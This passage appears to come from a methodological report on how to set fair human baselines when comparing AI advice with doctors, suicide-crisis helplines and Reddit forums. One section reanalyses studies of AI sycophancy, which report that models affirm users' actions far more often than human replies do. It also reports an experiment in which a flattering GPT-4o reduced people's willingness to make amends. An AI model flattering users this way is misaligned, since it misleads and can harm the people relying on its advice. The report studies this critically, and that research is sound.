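The size and direction of time pressure's effect therefore depend on the decision, so an evaluator can't make an untimed baseline realistic by deducting a few points. Prescriptions are also a narrow measure. Time may matter much more for explanations and warnings, which administrative data don't record.

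### Three clinician baselines in AI studies

Studies that compare AI with clinicians, or with clinicians who use AI, differ greatly in the conditions they give the humans. The table describes only the clinicians who worked without AI in the Penda study, a Microsoft study, and the 2026 revision of the NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues.

| | Penda | Microsoft | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 49 clinical officers | 21 generalist doctors | 101 generalist doctors |
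| Cases | Their own patients | Difficult cases from a medical journal | Questions that other doctors had sent to specialists |
| Tools | Usual records, laboratory and pharmacy | No search engines or other online references | Internet and medical references |
| Time per case | Median of 13 minutes | No limit; average of 11.8 minutes | Two people excluded for averaging under 1 or over 28 minutes |
| Help from others | Colleagues in the clinic, referral | None | Not among the permitted resources |
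| Communication | Talked to patients; raters saw only the notes | Typed questions to an AI holding the case file | Wrote a plan from a written case |

The Penda clinicians worked under normal conditions, so the study comes closest to measuring everyday care. They may still look better than clinicians elsewhere in Kenya. Penda audits its clinics, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Many of the clinicians had probably also learned from a previous version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in 2024. Their visits were also fairly long, whereas *Drug use patterns at a Kenyan referral hospital* reports a mean consultation of 4.26 minutes. However, scoring only the notes probably made the clinicians look worse than they were. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped analyse the results.

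*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported that Microsoft's AI system diagnosed 80% of cases correctly and doctors 20%. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient, and the doctor or AI then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. The doctors worked without their usual references. Because the cases are available online, the researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, AI models or other online sources of medical information.

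The bigger problem is that the doctors couldn't ask a colleague or refer the patient. The cases came from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for difficulty and teaching value. A family doctor would usually refer such a patient to a specialist, but the study gave credit only for a diagnosis. The researchers also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The work was easier than usual in some ways, since test results came back at once and no other patients were waiting, but overall the setting almost certainly made the doctors look worse than they would in practice.

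Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their measurement of doctors a "first-order approximation". They also ask whether AI should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. The 20% figure is the accuracy of generalists working alone on extremely hard cases, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. It therefore doesn't measure how accurate doctors are in ordinary appointments.

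In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues used cases that weren't available online, so they could let doctors search the internet. In the first version of the study, ten doctors worked on 30 cases, and the best AI model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the doctors on safety. For the revision, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with anything they liked, including AI. The cases done with conventional resources provide a baseline without AI, though many doctors now use AI at work.

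The doctors could consult good references, but two unusual features of their task make them look worse than they are in practice. The study tested generalists at the point where they would normally ask a specialist, and it scored their written plans as if each were a complete consultation. Wu and colleagues suggest that generalists may not see it as their job to spell out all the counselling and follow-up, even when the instructions ask for it.

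Other features of the study make the doctors look better. The researchers had added missing details to some cases, the doctors had volunteered, and about half worked at academic medical centres. The doctors also knew it was a test, so the know-do gap applies. It isn't clear which set of biases is larger. A fairer test of generalists would accept "ask a specialist" as an answer and then score the specialist's advice, counting any harm from the wait.

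### Conditions to match or report

Evaluators who can't observe professionals at work can at least make the test resemble that work. If that is impractical, their report should state how the test differed and whether the difference probably raised or lowered the human score.

| Condition | Why it matters | What to match or report |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Unlimited time may flatter professionals, while a request to finish many cases may make them careless | Use the normal appointment length, including time for notes, and report the median and range. Keep fast answers unless the person clearly wasn't trying |
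| Interruptions | A doctor may have a full waiting room, and a helpline worker may be handling two chats at once | Give cases in a queue with typical interruptions, or state that there were none |
| Access to records | A regular doctor can see past results and current medicines | Provide the usual records, even if the AI's users wouldn't type in the same details |
| Reference tools and colleagues | Professionals look things up, ask for a second opinion and refer | Allow what they use at work, accept referral as an answer, and state whether they could use AI |
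| Pay | Payment per case rewards speed, and commission rewards sales | Report how the professionals earn their income at work and what the study paid them |
| Chance of follow-up | Waiting can be safe if the professional will see the client again soon | Accept "come back in two days" as an answer, and score whether the plan would catch a problem in time |

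## Measuring helplines: who gets through and what they hear

Someone who rings a helpline may reach an experienced counsellor, a volunteer in their first month or nobody. A baseline for helplines therefore has to measure how many people get through as well as what they hear. Most research on what callers hear has studied suicide-prevention lines. Sending test clients to these lines is hard to justify, so researchers have mostly listened to real calls.

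### Listening to real calls

In silent monitoring, a trained rater listens to real helpline calls and scores them without taking part. The rater notes what the helper does, such as asking about suicidal thoughts or agreeing on a plan, and judges how distressed the caller seems at the start and at the end. RAND, a research organisation that monitored lines in California, designed its scoring protocol so that raters could work quickly and agree with one another.

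The callers and their problems are real, which is the method's great strength. But raters know only what callers say about themselves. If a helper never asks about suicide and the caller doesn't mention it, the rater can't tell whether the helper missed a suicidal caller.

| Method | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent monitoring | What helpers say to real callers | Can't detect a danger that nobody mentions |
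| Test calls | Whether anyone answers, and whether the answer to a known problem is right | Take up the line, and work only for problems a tester can act out |
| Staff reports | What helpers noticed and did | Leave out whatever the helper missed |
| Caller surveys | Whether callers felt helped | Leave out people who hung up or declined to take part |
| Later follow-up | What callers did next | Many callers are anonymous or can't be reached |

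*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) used questionnaires that counsellors filled in about 491 callers they had judged to be at imminent risk of suicide. The counsellors reported that about three quarters of these callers had cooperated in keeping themselves safe. The figures exclude callers whose risk the counsellors missed. Counsellors also rarely learn what happens to callers afterwards. In *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* (Shields, Adams and colleagues, 2025), one counsellor said that after most calls "we really just don't know".

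### American crisis lines in 2003 and 2004

The best-known silent monitoring study is now more than twenty years old. For *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), Brian Mishara and colleagues listened to 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres and analysed in detail 1,431 crisis calls made between August 2003 and May 2004.

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) summarises the results. Helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts. In 15.6% of calls they fell below minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. On four calls the helper told the caller to go through with suicide. The researchers twice started an emergency rescue for a caller in imminent danger because the helper had not. Yet callers' condition improved on average during the call, and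 it improved more when helpers were supportive and made good contact.

Reporting only the average would have hidden the four calls. If all four were among the 1,431, the rate was about 3 per 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 7 per 1,000. A study of this size can show that people sometimes make such an error, but it can't give a precise rate to compare with an AI's.

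The 50.5% doesn't measure how often advice was unsafe, because many people who call crisis lines aren't suicidal. In a later Californian study, 21% of callers were thinking about suicide. If the share was the same in 2003 and helpers skipped the question at random, about 11% of callers would have been suicidal and not asked about it. The real figure was probably lower, because some suicidal callers raise the subject themselves and helpers are more likely to ask when a caller sounds desperate.

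These figures shouldn't serve as a baseline for a current AI. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* explains that evaluations published in 2007, including Mishara's, highlighted the need for a clear policy on callers in imminent danger. Another of these evaluations found that centres started a rescue in only 37.9% of cases where the caller had done something to kill themselves just before ringing. The national line has since recommended that helpers ask every caller about current and recent suicidal thoughts and about past attempts.

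### Later monitoring

In 2014, two RAND raters visited ten Californian helplines and listened to 241 calls. *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) reports that helpers asked 69% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, but only 25% about recent thoughts and 21% about past attempts. Just under half of the callers became less distressed during the call, and most of the others were no more or less distressed. About 30% of calls needed a referral to another service, and the raters judged half of those referrals limited. Some helpers had out-of-date directories, and some places had no suitable service. The helpers knew someone might be listening, so ordinary practice may have been worse.

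In *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one centre to 57% at another. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, so results for crisis lines depend heavily on which centres a study samples.

Other differences between the centres are less certain. The share of callers who became less distressed ranged from 28% to 64%, with an average of 43%. But the raters heard only about 24 calls per centre. If every centre had a true rate of 43%, samples of that size would typically give results from 23% to 63%. Researchers need far more calls from each centre to compare them.

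The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs the Veterans Crisis Line, whose quality staff score live and recorded contacts against 48 standards, according to GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025). In fiscal year 2024, they failed responders on the basic suicide risk assessment in 2.5% of about 34,000 contacts. That standard is fairly strict, because a responder who asks "you aren't thinking of killing yourself, are you?" fails. Responders did much worse on the more detailed questions about a caller's suicidal plan and intent, failing in 18.9% of the 10,522 contacts to which the standard applied.

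The contrast with 2003 suggests that a well-funded line can get nearly all its staff to ask the first question, but it doesn't show how much crisis lines in general have improved. The veterans' line employs its responders, and its own staff do the scoring. The US national line is a network of more than 200 independent centres, and Shields and colleagues write that little is known about the quality of its care.

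### Does training change what callers get?

In 2008 and 2009, Madelyn Gould and other researchers ran a randomised trial across the national network. Centres received a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training at different times, so centres still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Silent monitors scored 1,507 calls.

Hoffberg and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence on what happens during calls. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors were more likely to seem less suicidal (odds ratio 1.74), less overwhelmed (1.46) and more hopeful (1.35) by the end of the call. If 30 in 100 callers seemed less suicidal after speaking to an untrained counsellor, an odds ratio of 1.74 would imply about 43 in 100 after speaking to a trained one.

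But the trained counsellors were no more likely to ask about suicide plans, intent or earlier attempts. A rubric that covered only risk questions or only callers' moods would have captured just part of this result, so evaluators who compare an AI with a crisis line should report both.

The trial compared one kind of call with another, so it shows that what counsellors do makes a difference, but not how callers would have fared if nobody had answered.

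### Why feeling better during a call isn't proof

Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials. Many of the others just compared callers at the start and end of a call, and callers can improve in that time for reasons unrelated to the helper.

People tend to ring when they feel worst, and an intense feeling often fades within half an hour regardless of what anyone says. Suppose 45 in 100 callers are calmer after 15 minutes on the phone, but 30 would have been calmer after 15 minutes alone. The call then accounts for only 15 of the 45. Raters who have just heard a kind conversation may also expect the caller to sound calmer, and callers who get angry and hang up may have no final score. Many studies also left out the callers at highest risk.

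*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of telephone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the studies share the same flaw. Some results are also much weaker than the averages suggest. In a study of 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec, which Hoffberg and colleagues also review, suicidal urgency fell in 16% of calls, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 7.8%.

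A control group would solve the problem, but *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* notes that ethical considerations limit its use. Researchers cannot randomly leave suicidal people's calls unanswered. They might instead compare people who happened to call at a busy minute with people who called at a quiet one, and follow up both groups whether or not they got through. This would require thousands of callers and a way to trace them, and tracing is difficult on lines that promise anonymity.

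### What callers say two weeks later

The most favourable figures come from callers themselves. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers in 2020 and 2021, on average 13 days after their calls. 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves. But 40.8% had thought about suicide again since the call.

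Unhappy callers could have dropped out of the sample at every stage. Counsellors chose which callers to approach, on shifts set aside for the purpose, and asked them only at the end of the call. They didn't ask callers who needed emergency services and couldn't ask those who had hung up. Of the 1,169 people they asked, 900 agreed to be contacted. The researchers selected 642 of these, and about 70% of those eligible completed an interview.

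The 88.1% also can't be the share of callers whose lives the line saved. In the same interviews, 111 people said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. Only 51 people in the whole sample said that the call hadn't stopped them or that they hadn't been at risk of acting, and three gave no answer. So at least 57 people said both that they had been not at all likely to act and that the call had stopped them. They may have meant that the call made them feel safer, which matters but is different from preventing a suicide.

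The way researchers ask can also affect the answers. In an earlier study of the line's chat service, only about two thirds of suicidal users said the chat had been helpful. Gould and colleagues point out that those users answered an automated survey, whereas a person interviewed the callers. An evaluator who compares a chatbot's pop-up ratings with telephone interviews of helpline callers could easily mistake the difference in method for a difference in quality.

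### Following callers through records

Official records avoid the problem of people who don't respond. One of the studies in the review by Hoffberg and colleagues matched older users of a Hong Kong helpline with coroners' files. Among men, the suicide rate was 86.3 per 100,000 for helpline users and 32.6 for the general older population. People who ring a helpline are already at higher risk, so this difference doesn't show that the helpline was harmful. Any comparison of suicide rates between people who do and don't confide in an AI needs the same caution.

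Records are more useful for measuring what callers do after the call. A study of the Veterans Crisis Line linked calls to medical files and found that most callers referred for care attended in person within a week. *Identifying Staff Behaviors and Client Outcomes of High-Performing Staff*, a study of a line for homeless veterans, combined such records with ratings of what staff said. The researchers scored three recorded calls from each of 20 staff members without knowing how managers had rated the staff. Staff with top performance ratings were less likely to give inappropriate advice than average staff, and their clients used more health care afterwards. The study covered only 60 calls and no poor performers, but an evaluator could use the same design with a random sample of staff.

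### Who gets through

The national line became the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in July 2022, when people could first reach it by dialling 988. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) covers the 19.1 million calls, texts and chats that the line routed to its centres from then until September 2025.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all contacts | 68% | 18% | 15% |
| Share answered | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 70% to 99%, depending on the month |
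| Average wait, depending on the month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

Someone who would otherwise type to a chatbot may well prefer to text or chat with a helpline, so the figures for calls can make the alternative look steadier than it is. Texts and chats had their worst months when demand jumped, as in June and July 2024. Demand is still growing. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) reports that contacts rose 23% in fiscal year 2025.

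In September 2025 local centres answered between 57% and 100% of calls, depending on the state. Callers in the state with the lowest rate had a better than 57% chance of reaching someone, because calls that a local centre doesn't pick up within about two minutes go to a national backup centre. The Spanish-language service had no such backup.

The overall answer rate also leaves out anyone who gives up before choosing a service from the menu. It counts hang-ups as failures, although some people who hang up have changed their minds rather than lost patience. Because the data count contacts rather than people, someone who hangs up after a minute and gets through on the second try appears as one failure and one success.

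### Multiplying reach by quality

Suppose a helpline answers 90% of calls and handles 80% of the answered ones acceptably. The share of callers who get acceptable help is then:

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72%

Of every 100 callers, 72 reached someone who handled the call acceptably, 18 reached someone who handled it badly, and 10 reached nobody. The helpline therefore handled 80% of answered calls acceptably, but only 72% of all calls. An AI adviser that was always available and handled 75% of the same problems acceptably would do worse than the helpline did on answered calls, but better than it did overall.

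Now suppose that half of the people who didn't get through ring again and succeed. The helpline then reaches 95% of callers and gives acceptable help to 76%, slightly more than the AI. Which service does better therefore depends on how many people try again, which the published answer rates don't measure. To get an unsafe-advice rate from this result, the evaluator would also have to estimate how many of the people who didn't get acceptable help were left exposed to serious harm.

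The simple multiplication assumes quality is the same at all hours. If helpers are more rushed when the line is busy, and raters listen mostly on quiet weekday mornings, the 80% will be too high. It is safer to measure both reach and quality at different times of the week and weight the results by how many people try to get through.

### Staffing and two chats at once

Psychiatric News Alert's *988 Call Centers Report Staffing, Recruitment Challenges* (2026) describes a survey of leaders at 159 of the line's centres, about 77% of them. Among the leaders, 71% said their centre was understaffed, 80% reported difficulty recruiting and 79% reported difficulty keeping staff. Leaders who need more funding have a reason to emphasise shortages, but the figures fit what state officials told GAO about stressful work, uncompetitive pay and night shifts.

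High turnover can lower quality as well as reach. In the Quebec study, callers' suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with at least 140 hours of experience and during 12.2% of calls taken by less experienced ones. Volunteers and paid staff did not differ significantly overall. A fair sample of helpers should therefore include newcomers in proportion to the calls they take.

Helpers who work by text may also have to divide their attention. The Veterans Crisis Line answered 99% of its phone calls, after an average of nine seconds, but it expected its text and chat responders to handle two people at once when demand required it. GAO found more than 1,500 instances of a responder having more than two chats open, which broke the line's rules. A new chat platform has enforced the limit of two since August 2024.

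Users abandoned 5% of chats that overlapped with another and 2% of those that didn't. The overlap may not have caused this difference, because chats overlap most at busy times, when waits are longer anyway. In GAO's survey, 43% of chat responders said their workload could make it difficult to be fully attentive to people's needs and keep them safe, compared with 31% of those answering the main phone line. When GAO reported, the crisis line hadn't assessed how overlapping chats affected the quality of its service. An evaluator who recruits counsellors to answer one test chat at a time will test them under better conditions than many users get.

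### Test calls to information and triage lines

When a question has a known answer, test calls can measure reach and accuracy together. In 2004 GAO tested 1-800-MEDICARE, the helpline for the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. GAO staff made 420 calls, asking each of six questions 70 times. They got an accurate answer in 61% of calls, an inaccurate one in 29% and no answer in 10%. Excluding the calls that got no answer would raise the accuracy rate to about 68%, which would overstate a caller's chance of getting an accurate answer.

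The 420 calls give a fairly precise estimate of accuracy on those six questions, but accuracy across everything people ask Medicare could differ, because the questions callers actually ask may be easier or harder.

Telephone triage lines, where a nurse usually decides how urgently a caller needs care, are harder to score. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the research on out-of-hours services. In studies of real patients, triage was safe in 97% of all contacts and 89% of highly urgent ones. In studies that used simulated patients with high-risk problems, it was safe in only 46%.

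Part of the gap between 97% and 46% comes from the choice of cases, since most real callers have minor problems that are hard to get dangerously wrong. This can't fully explain the gap between 89% and 46%, because both figures concern urgent cases. Test callers may have presented unusually difficult problems, or revealed symptoms only when asked. Studies of real patients can also miss mistakes that did no harm. An AI tested on scripted emergencies should be compared with the 46%, and only if the scripts are similarly difficult. Comparing it with the 97% would make it look far more dangerous than it is.

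### Why covert calls to crisis lines are harder to justify

A test caller who pretends to be suicidal may keep a counsellor from someone who really is, whereas asking Medicare about a wheelchair only takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time. The risk is serious on a line that loses one call in ten. Restricting test calls to quiet hours would reduce it, but would miss the busy hours, when quality is probably worst.

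A convincing performance could also lead the counsellor to send an ambulance or the police to a person who doesn't need them. The tester could reveal the deception before that happens, but then the researchers wouldn't learn whether the counsellor would have sent help. The counsellor may also go home worrying about someone who doesn't exist. About half of the veterans' line responders who answered GAO's survey said they already felt burned out.

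The case for covert calls is that no other method shows how often counsellors miss a danger the caller hasn't mentioned. Researchers can get some of this information with less risk. They can put scripted cases to off-duty counsellors who know it is a test, though the results will probably make counsellors look better than they are. They can also make covert calls about less dangerous problems, such as loneliness after a divorce, if the centre and its staff have agreed in advance and the tester rings off when the line is busy.

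Silent monitoring is usually the better choice for suicidal callers, but it has ethical problems of its own. Callers may not realise that a researcher is listening, and a rater may hear a helper leave someone in danger. Before the study starts, researchers need to agree on when the rater must step in. Mishara's team stepped in twice. At the Veterans Crisis Line, if monitors hear a risk that the responder hasn't dealt with, they alert a supervisor, who can have the responder contact the person again. The rater should record the helper's score before stepping in, because otherwise the rescue will make the human baseline look safer than it was.

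## Sampling the answers on online forums

Forum advice is much easier to collect than helpline advice, because the question and the replies, with their times and votes, are all on a public page. This is probably why so many comparisons of AI with people use Reddit, a site with thousands of forums whose members vote replies up or down. But a thread can contain hundreds of replies, so researchers who want one human answer to compare with the AI's have to choose among them.

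### One thread, three unsafe-advice rates

Suppose someone posts late one evening that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. The cause could be a blood clot, which needs urgent medical attention. Ten people reply, and three give unsafe advice, such as massaging the leg or waiting a week. Two of the unsafe replies are among the first three. Later that night a nurse tells the person to get the leg checked at once, and her reply ends up with the most votes.

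| Replies sampled | Unsafe | Rate | Whose experience it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted reply | 0 of 1 | 0% | Someone who finds the thread months later and reads the reply at the top |
| All ten, or one at random | 3 of 10 | 30% | Someone who reads a few replies in no particular order |
| First three to arrive | 2 of 3 | 67% | The person who asked, if they read the early replies and went to bed |

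A rater can also judge the whole thread as one piece of advice by asking whether a sensible reader would come away knowing to see a doctor. This method is realistic for people who read every reply, but the thread is hard to score because the replies contradict each other.

Which rate to use depends on what the AI's users would have done without it. If they would have posted a question and waited, the rate should be measured on the early replies, but if they would have searched for an old thread, it should be measured on the answers the forum shows first.

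The top-voted reply isn't necessarily the best one. Votes depend partly on when a reply appeared, which is why *ComPO* (2024), a study of what different Reddit communities prefer, combines votes with posting times. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed which features of a reply are associated with getting more votes than another reply to the same post. After they adjusted for length, replies that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won 10 percentage points more often, and definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often. Both preferences raise safety concerns, because a careful reply to the person with the swollen calf might begin with questions and could lose to a confident one.

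### Which forum, which posts and how long a wait

The choice of forum largely determines who gives the advice. Verified physicians answer questions on r/AskDocs, but anyone can answer on most forums. The choice also affects the tone of the answers. People who post on r/AmITheAsshole describe a conflict and ask strangers to decide who was in the wrong, so commenters there are blunter than they might be with someone who only asked how to talk to her sister.

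The posts should resemble the questions people bring to the AI, but researchers often filter them for convenience. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) dropped posts from r/AmITheAsshole with fewer than 1,000 characters, while Kopka and colleagues dropped posts from r/AskDocs with more than 1,000. Both studies had reasons for their cutoffs, but the post lengths they kept barely overlap.

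Popular posts are another convenient sample, but they attract more and better replies than ordinary posts. Many posts get no reply in time to help, and a study that requires a human answer to every question will leave them out. The unsafe-advice rate has to include these posts, just as it includes helpline calls that nobody answers.

How quickly a reply must arrive to be useful depends on the question. Two days is soon enough for advice on paying off a credit card but not for advice on a possible blood clot. The evaluator should set a deadline for each type of question before looking at the replies, and count anything later as no answer. This is easy to do on forums because every reply is timestamped.

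### Does AI flatter people more than Reddit does?

The most prominent comparison of AI with forum users concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the person asking. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 AI models from 2025 or earlier on three sets of prompts and measured how often replies explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

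| Prompts | Source of the human answer | Humans affirming | AI affirming, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general questions about personal matters | Reddit replies and a few advice columns | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole | Top comment, which always blamed the poster | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions | None | Not measured | 47% |

In one post, someone had found no bins in a park and left their rubbish hanging on a tree. The top comment explained that visitors to parks without bins are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

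The headline result was that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. For the general questions, a table in the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, gives rates from 77% to 94% for the individual models, with an average of about 87%. That average is 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%, or more than 120% higher in relative terms. A 49% relative increase would have put the AI rate at about 58%.

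The 49% therefore appears to be an average of two differences in percentage points, 48 for the general questions and 51 for the r/AmITheAsshole posts. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the reader's view, which greatly understates the gap. Giving both rates, 39% for humans and 87% for chatbots, would have prevented the confusion. Giving both rates also works for the r/AmITheAsshole posts, where a relative difference can't be calculated because the human rate is zero.

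### What the 39% leaves out

The human rate of 39% comes from a narrow sample. According to the preprint, all but 39 of the 3,027 human answers came from Reddit, including 1,847 from one forum, r/LifeProTips. The researchers used the reply with the most votes or the best rating, so the figure describes the top reply in each thread.

It also covers fewer than a third of those replies. Cheng and colleagues sorted replies into those that explicitly affirmed the user's action, those that explicitly didn't, and those that did neither clearly. They had good reason to drop the last group, because their human annotators agreed well on the first two categories but poorly on the rest. Using the counts in the preprint, it is possible to put the dropped replies back in:

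| | Affirmed | Did not affirm | Neither clearly | Affirming share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

GPT-4o explicitly affirmed people only somewhat more often than Reddit did, but Reddit's top replies disagreed with people about ten times as often as GPT-4o did. Mistral-7B, a small model, affirmed people slightly less often than Reddit did and still scored 77%, because it almost never disagreed with them. GPT-5 affirmed people more often than Reddit did and disagreed with them less. The finding is still worrying, because an adviser who never objects can be dangerous. But for some of the models it mainly reflects a lack of criticism, and it depends heavily on how critical the people they are compared with are.

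### Choosing posts by their verdict

For the second set of prompts, Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose top comment judged the poster to be in the wrong. That choice set the human rate at 0%, so any other adviser, human or AI, could only score the same or higher.

If a second group of Reddit users had judged the same 2,000 posts, they would have sided with some of the posters, and by this measure they would have looked sycophantic too. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites an earlier study of 625,000 verdicts on 32,000 dilemmas from the forum, which found that people were often divided. Cheng and colleagues did check their results against the judgements of online crowd workers, and report that the findings held.

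The selection also makes the gap much larger than it would be across all posts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which used 22,451 dilemmas from the same forum, 63% of the labels cleared the poster and 27% blamed them. Suppose a model sides with 51% of the posters Reddit blames and 95% of those Reddit clears. In a sample with the natural mix, roughly 30 blamed posters for every 70 cleared, the model would side with 82% of posters and Reddit with 70%, a gap of 12 percentage points rather than 51.

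The 51% is still valid as a miss rate, like under-triage, and flattery is most likely to harm people who have behaved badly. But it should be reported with a false-alarm rate, just as under-triage should be reported with over-triage. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers. It included 2,000 posts with each verdict, so it could measure errors in both directions.

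Models again varied widely around the average. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Gemini sided with 18% of blamed posters and Qwen with 79%. In the main test, the models could answer only with the forum's abbreviations for "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong", which is not how people use a chatbot. When the researchers let the models reply freely, the average rose from 51% to 56%.

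### Strangers on Reddit and friends at home

The most important objection to the study's baseline is that few people would have taken these problems to Reddit. Former users of the wellbeing chatbot Ash, for example, were far more likely to rely on friends, family or a partner than on forums. Tappin argues that a spouse or friend might well flatter people more than a stranger would, perhaps even more than a sycophantic chatbot.

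Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, add that Reddit users are unusually harsh even for strangers, because the norm on the site is "to be argumentative". They cite Movva and colleagues, who highlight Reddit users' preferences for encouragement, confident answers, slang and jokes rather than argument. The claim may still be true, especially of a forum where people go to be judged. The AI's lead doesn't depend entirely on Reddit, since Maier and colleagues also found that ChatGPT gave more affirmation than human strangers did in live chats (87% against 47%).

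Evidence about friends is indirect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a set of five studies with 3,075 participants, people associated feeling understood and validated more with close friends and family than with AI. This finding fits Tappin's suspicion, but it concerns what people look for in friends, not how often friends tell them they were right. The paper also points out that close relationships can supply honest pushback. A friend who knows both sides of a quarrel has information that neither Reddit nor a chatbot has.

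In July 2026, *Science* printed a letter on the dispute, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes passages in which Meng wrote that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not capture real social interactions, and that people are likely to be sycophantic too.

In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues argued that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Many users treat it as a neutral outsider, so the researchers compared it with outsiders who had no stake in the conflict. They accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, and that it "remains an open question" whether people closer to the user would differ more or less from AI.

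The reply defends the study well as a test of neutrality. If someone consults a chatbot for an impartial opinion, it matters that the chatbot takes their side more often than impartial people do. But marginal risk depends on whom the user would otherwise have asked, whatever role they expect the AI to play. Until someone measures how often friends and relatives affirm people in comparable conflicts, we can't infer from the 48-point gap how much flattery AI has added to people's lives.

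The same amount of flattery may also have different effects depending on who gives it, which a baseline that only counts affirmations would not measure. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective. Most people know that a friend is on their side and can discount what the friend says, but they may not do the same with a chatbot.

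The same paper's evidence of harm doesn't compare AI with human advisers. In the live-chat experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. As Tappin points out, an AI told to condemn people is no closer than Reddit to the advice they would usually get without a chatbot. The experiment shows that an adviser's stance affects people, but not whether they would have been better off without the chatbot.

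### AI against the best reply in the thread

*When AI Gives Advice* reached a more favourable conclusion about AI using a similar source. The researchers began with the 1,000 top posts that asked for advice on r/getdisciplined, a forum about self-discipline with more than two million members. They removed posts about acute crises or self-harm and those without enough legible replies, then drew 50 at random from the remaining 300. For each post, they took the top-rated reply and one at the 90th percentile of votes in the thread, then had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer the same post.

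The raters didn't know which answers came from AI. They ranked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-rated Reddit reply for overall effectiveness, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

Taking the best replies to popular posts gives the humans an advantage. This makes the AI's win more convincing, since a model that beats the top reply would probably beat a typical one by more. An evaluator can reasonably use top replies to show that an AI is at least as good as a forum, but should not use them to show that it is worse, because ordinary users may never receive a reply that good.

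The result has other limits. The "experts" were people with experience of giving everyday advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches, human-resources staff and counsellors, and the researchers acknowledge that these people may not technically be experts. The raters judged how effective the advice seemed, and nobody followed it to see whether it worked. The raters also often recognised the AI's answers, so removing the labels only partly concealed the source. And since the study left out crises, it can't be used to estimate how often advice is unsafe in the cases where safety matters most.

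Some of the threads may have been in the models' training data as well. Reddit gave the researchers access only to posts up to April 2024, and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so the model could have been trained on some of the replies it was compared with. Newer threads reduce this problem, but more of their "human" replies may come from AI.

### Health advice from forums

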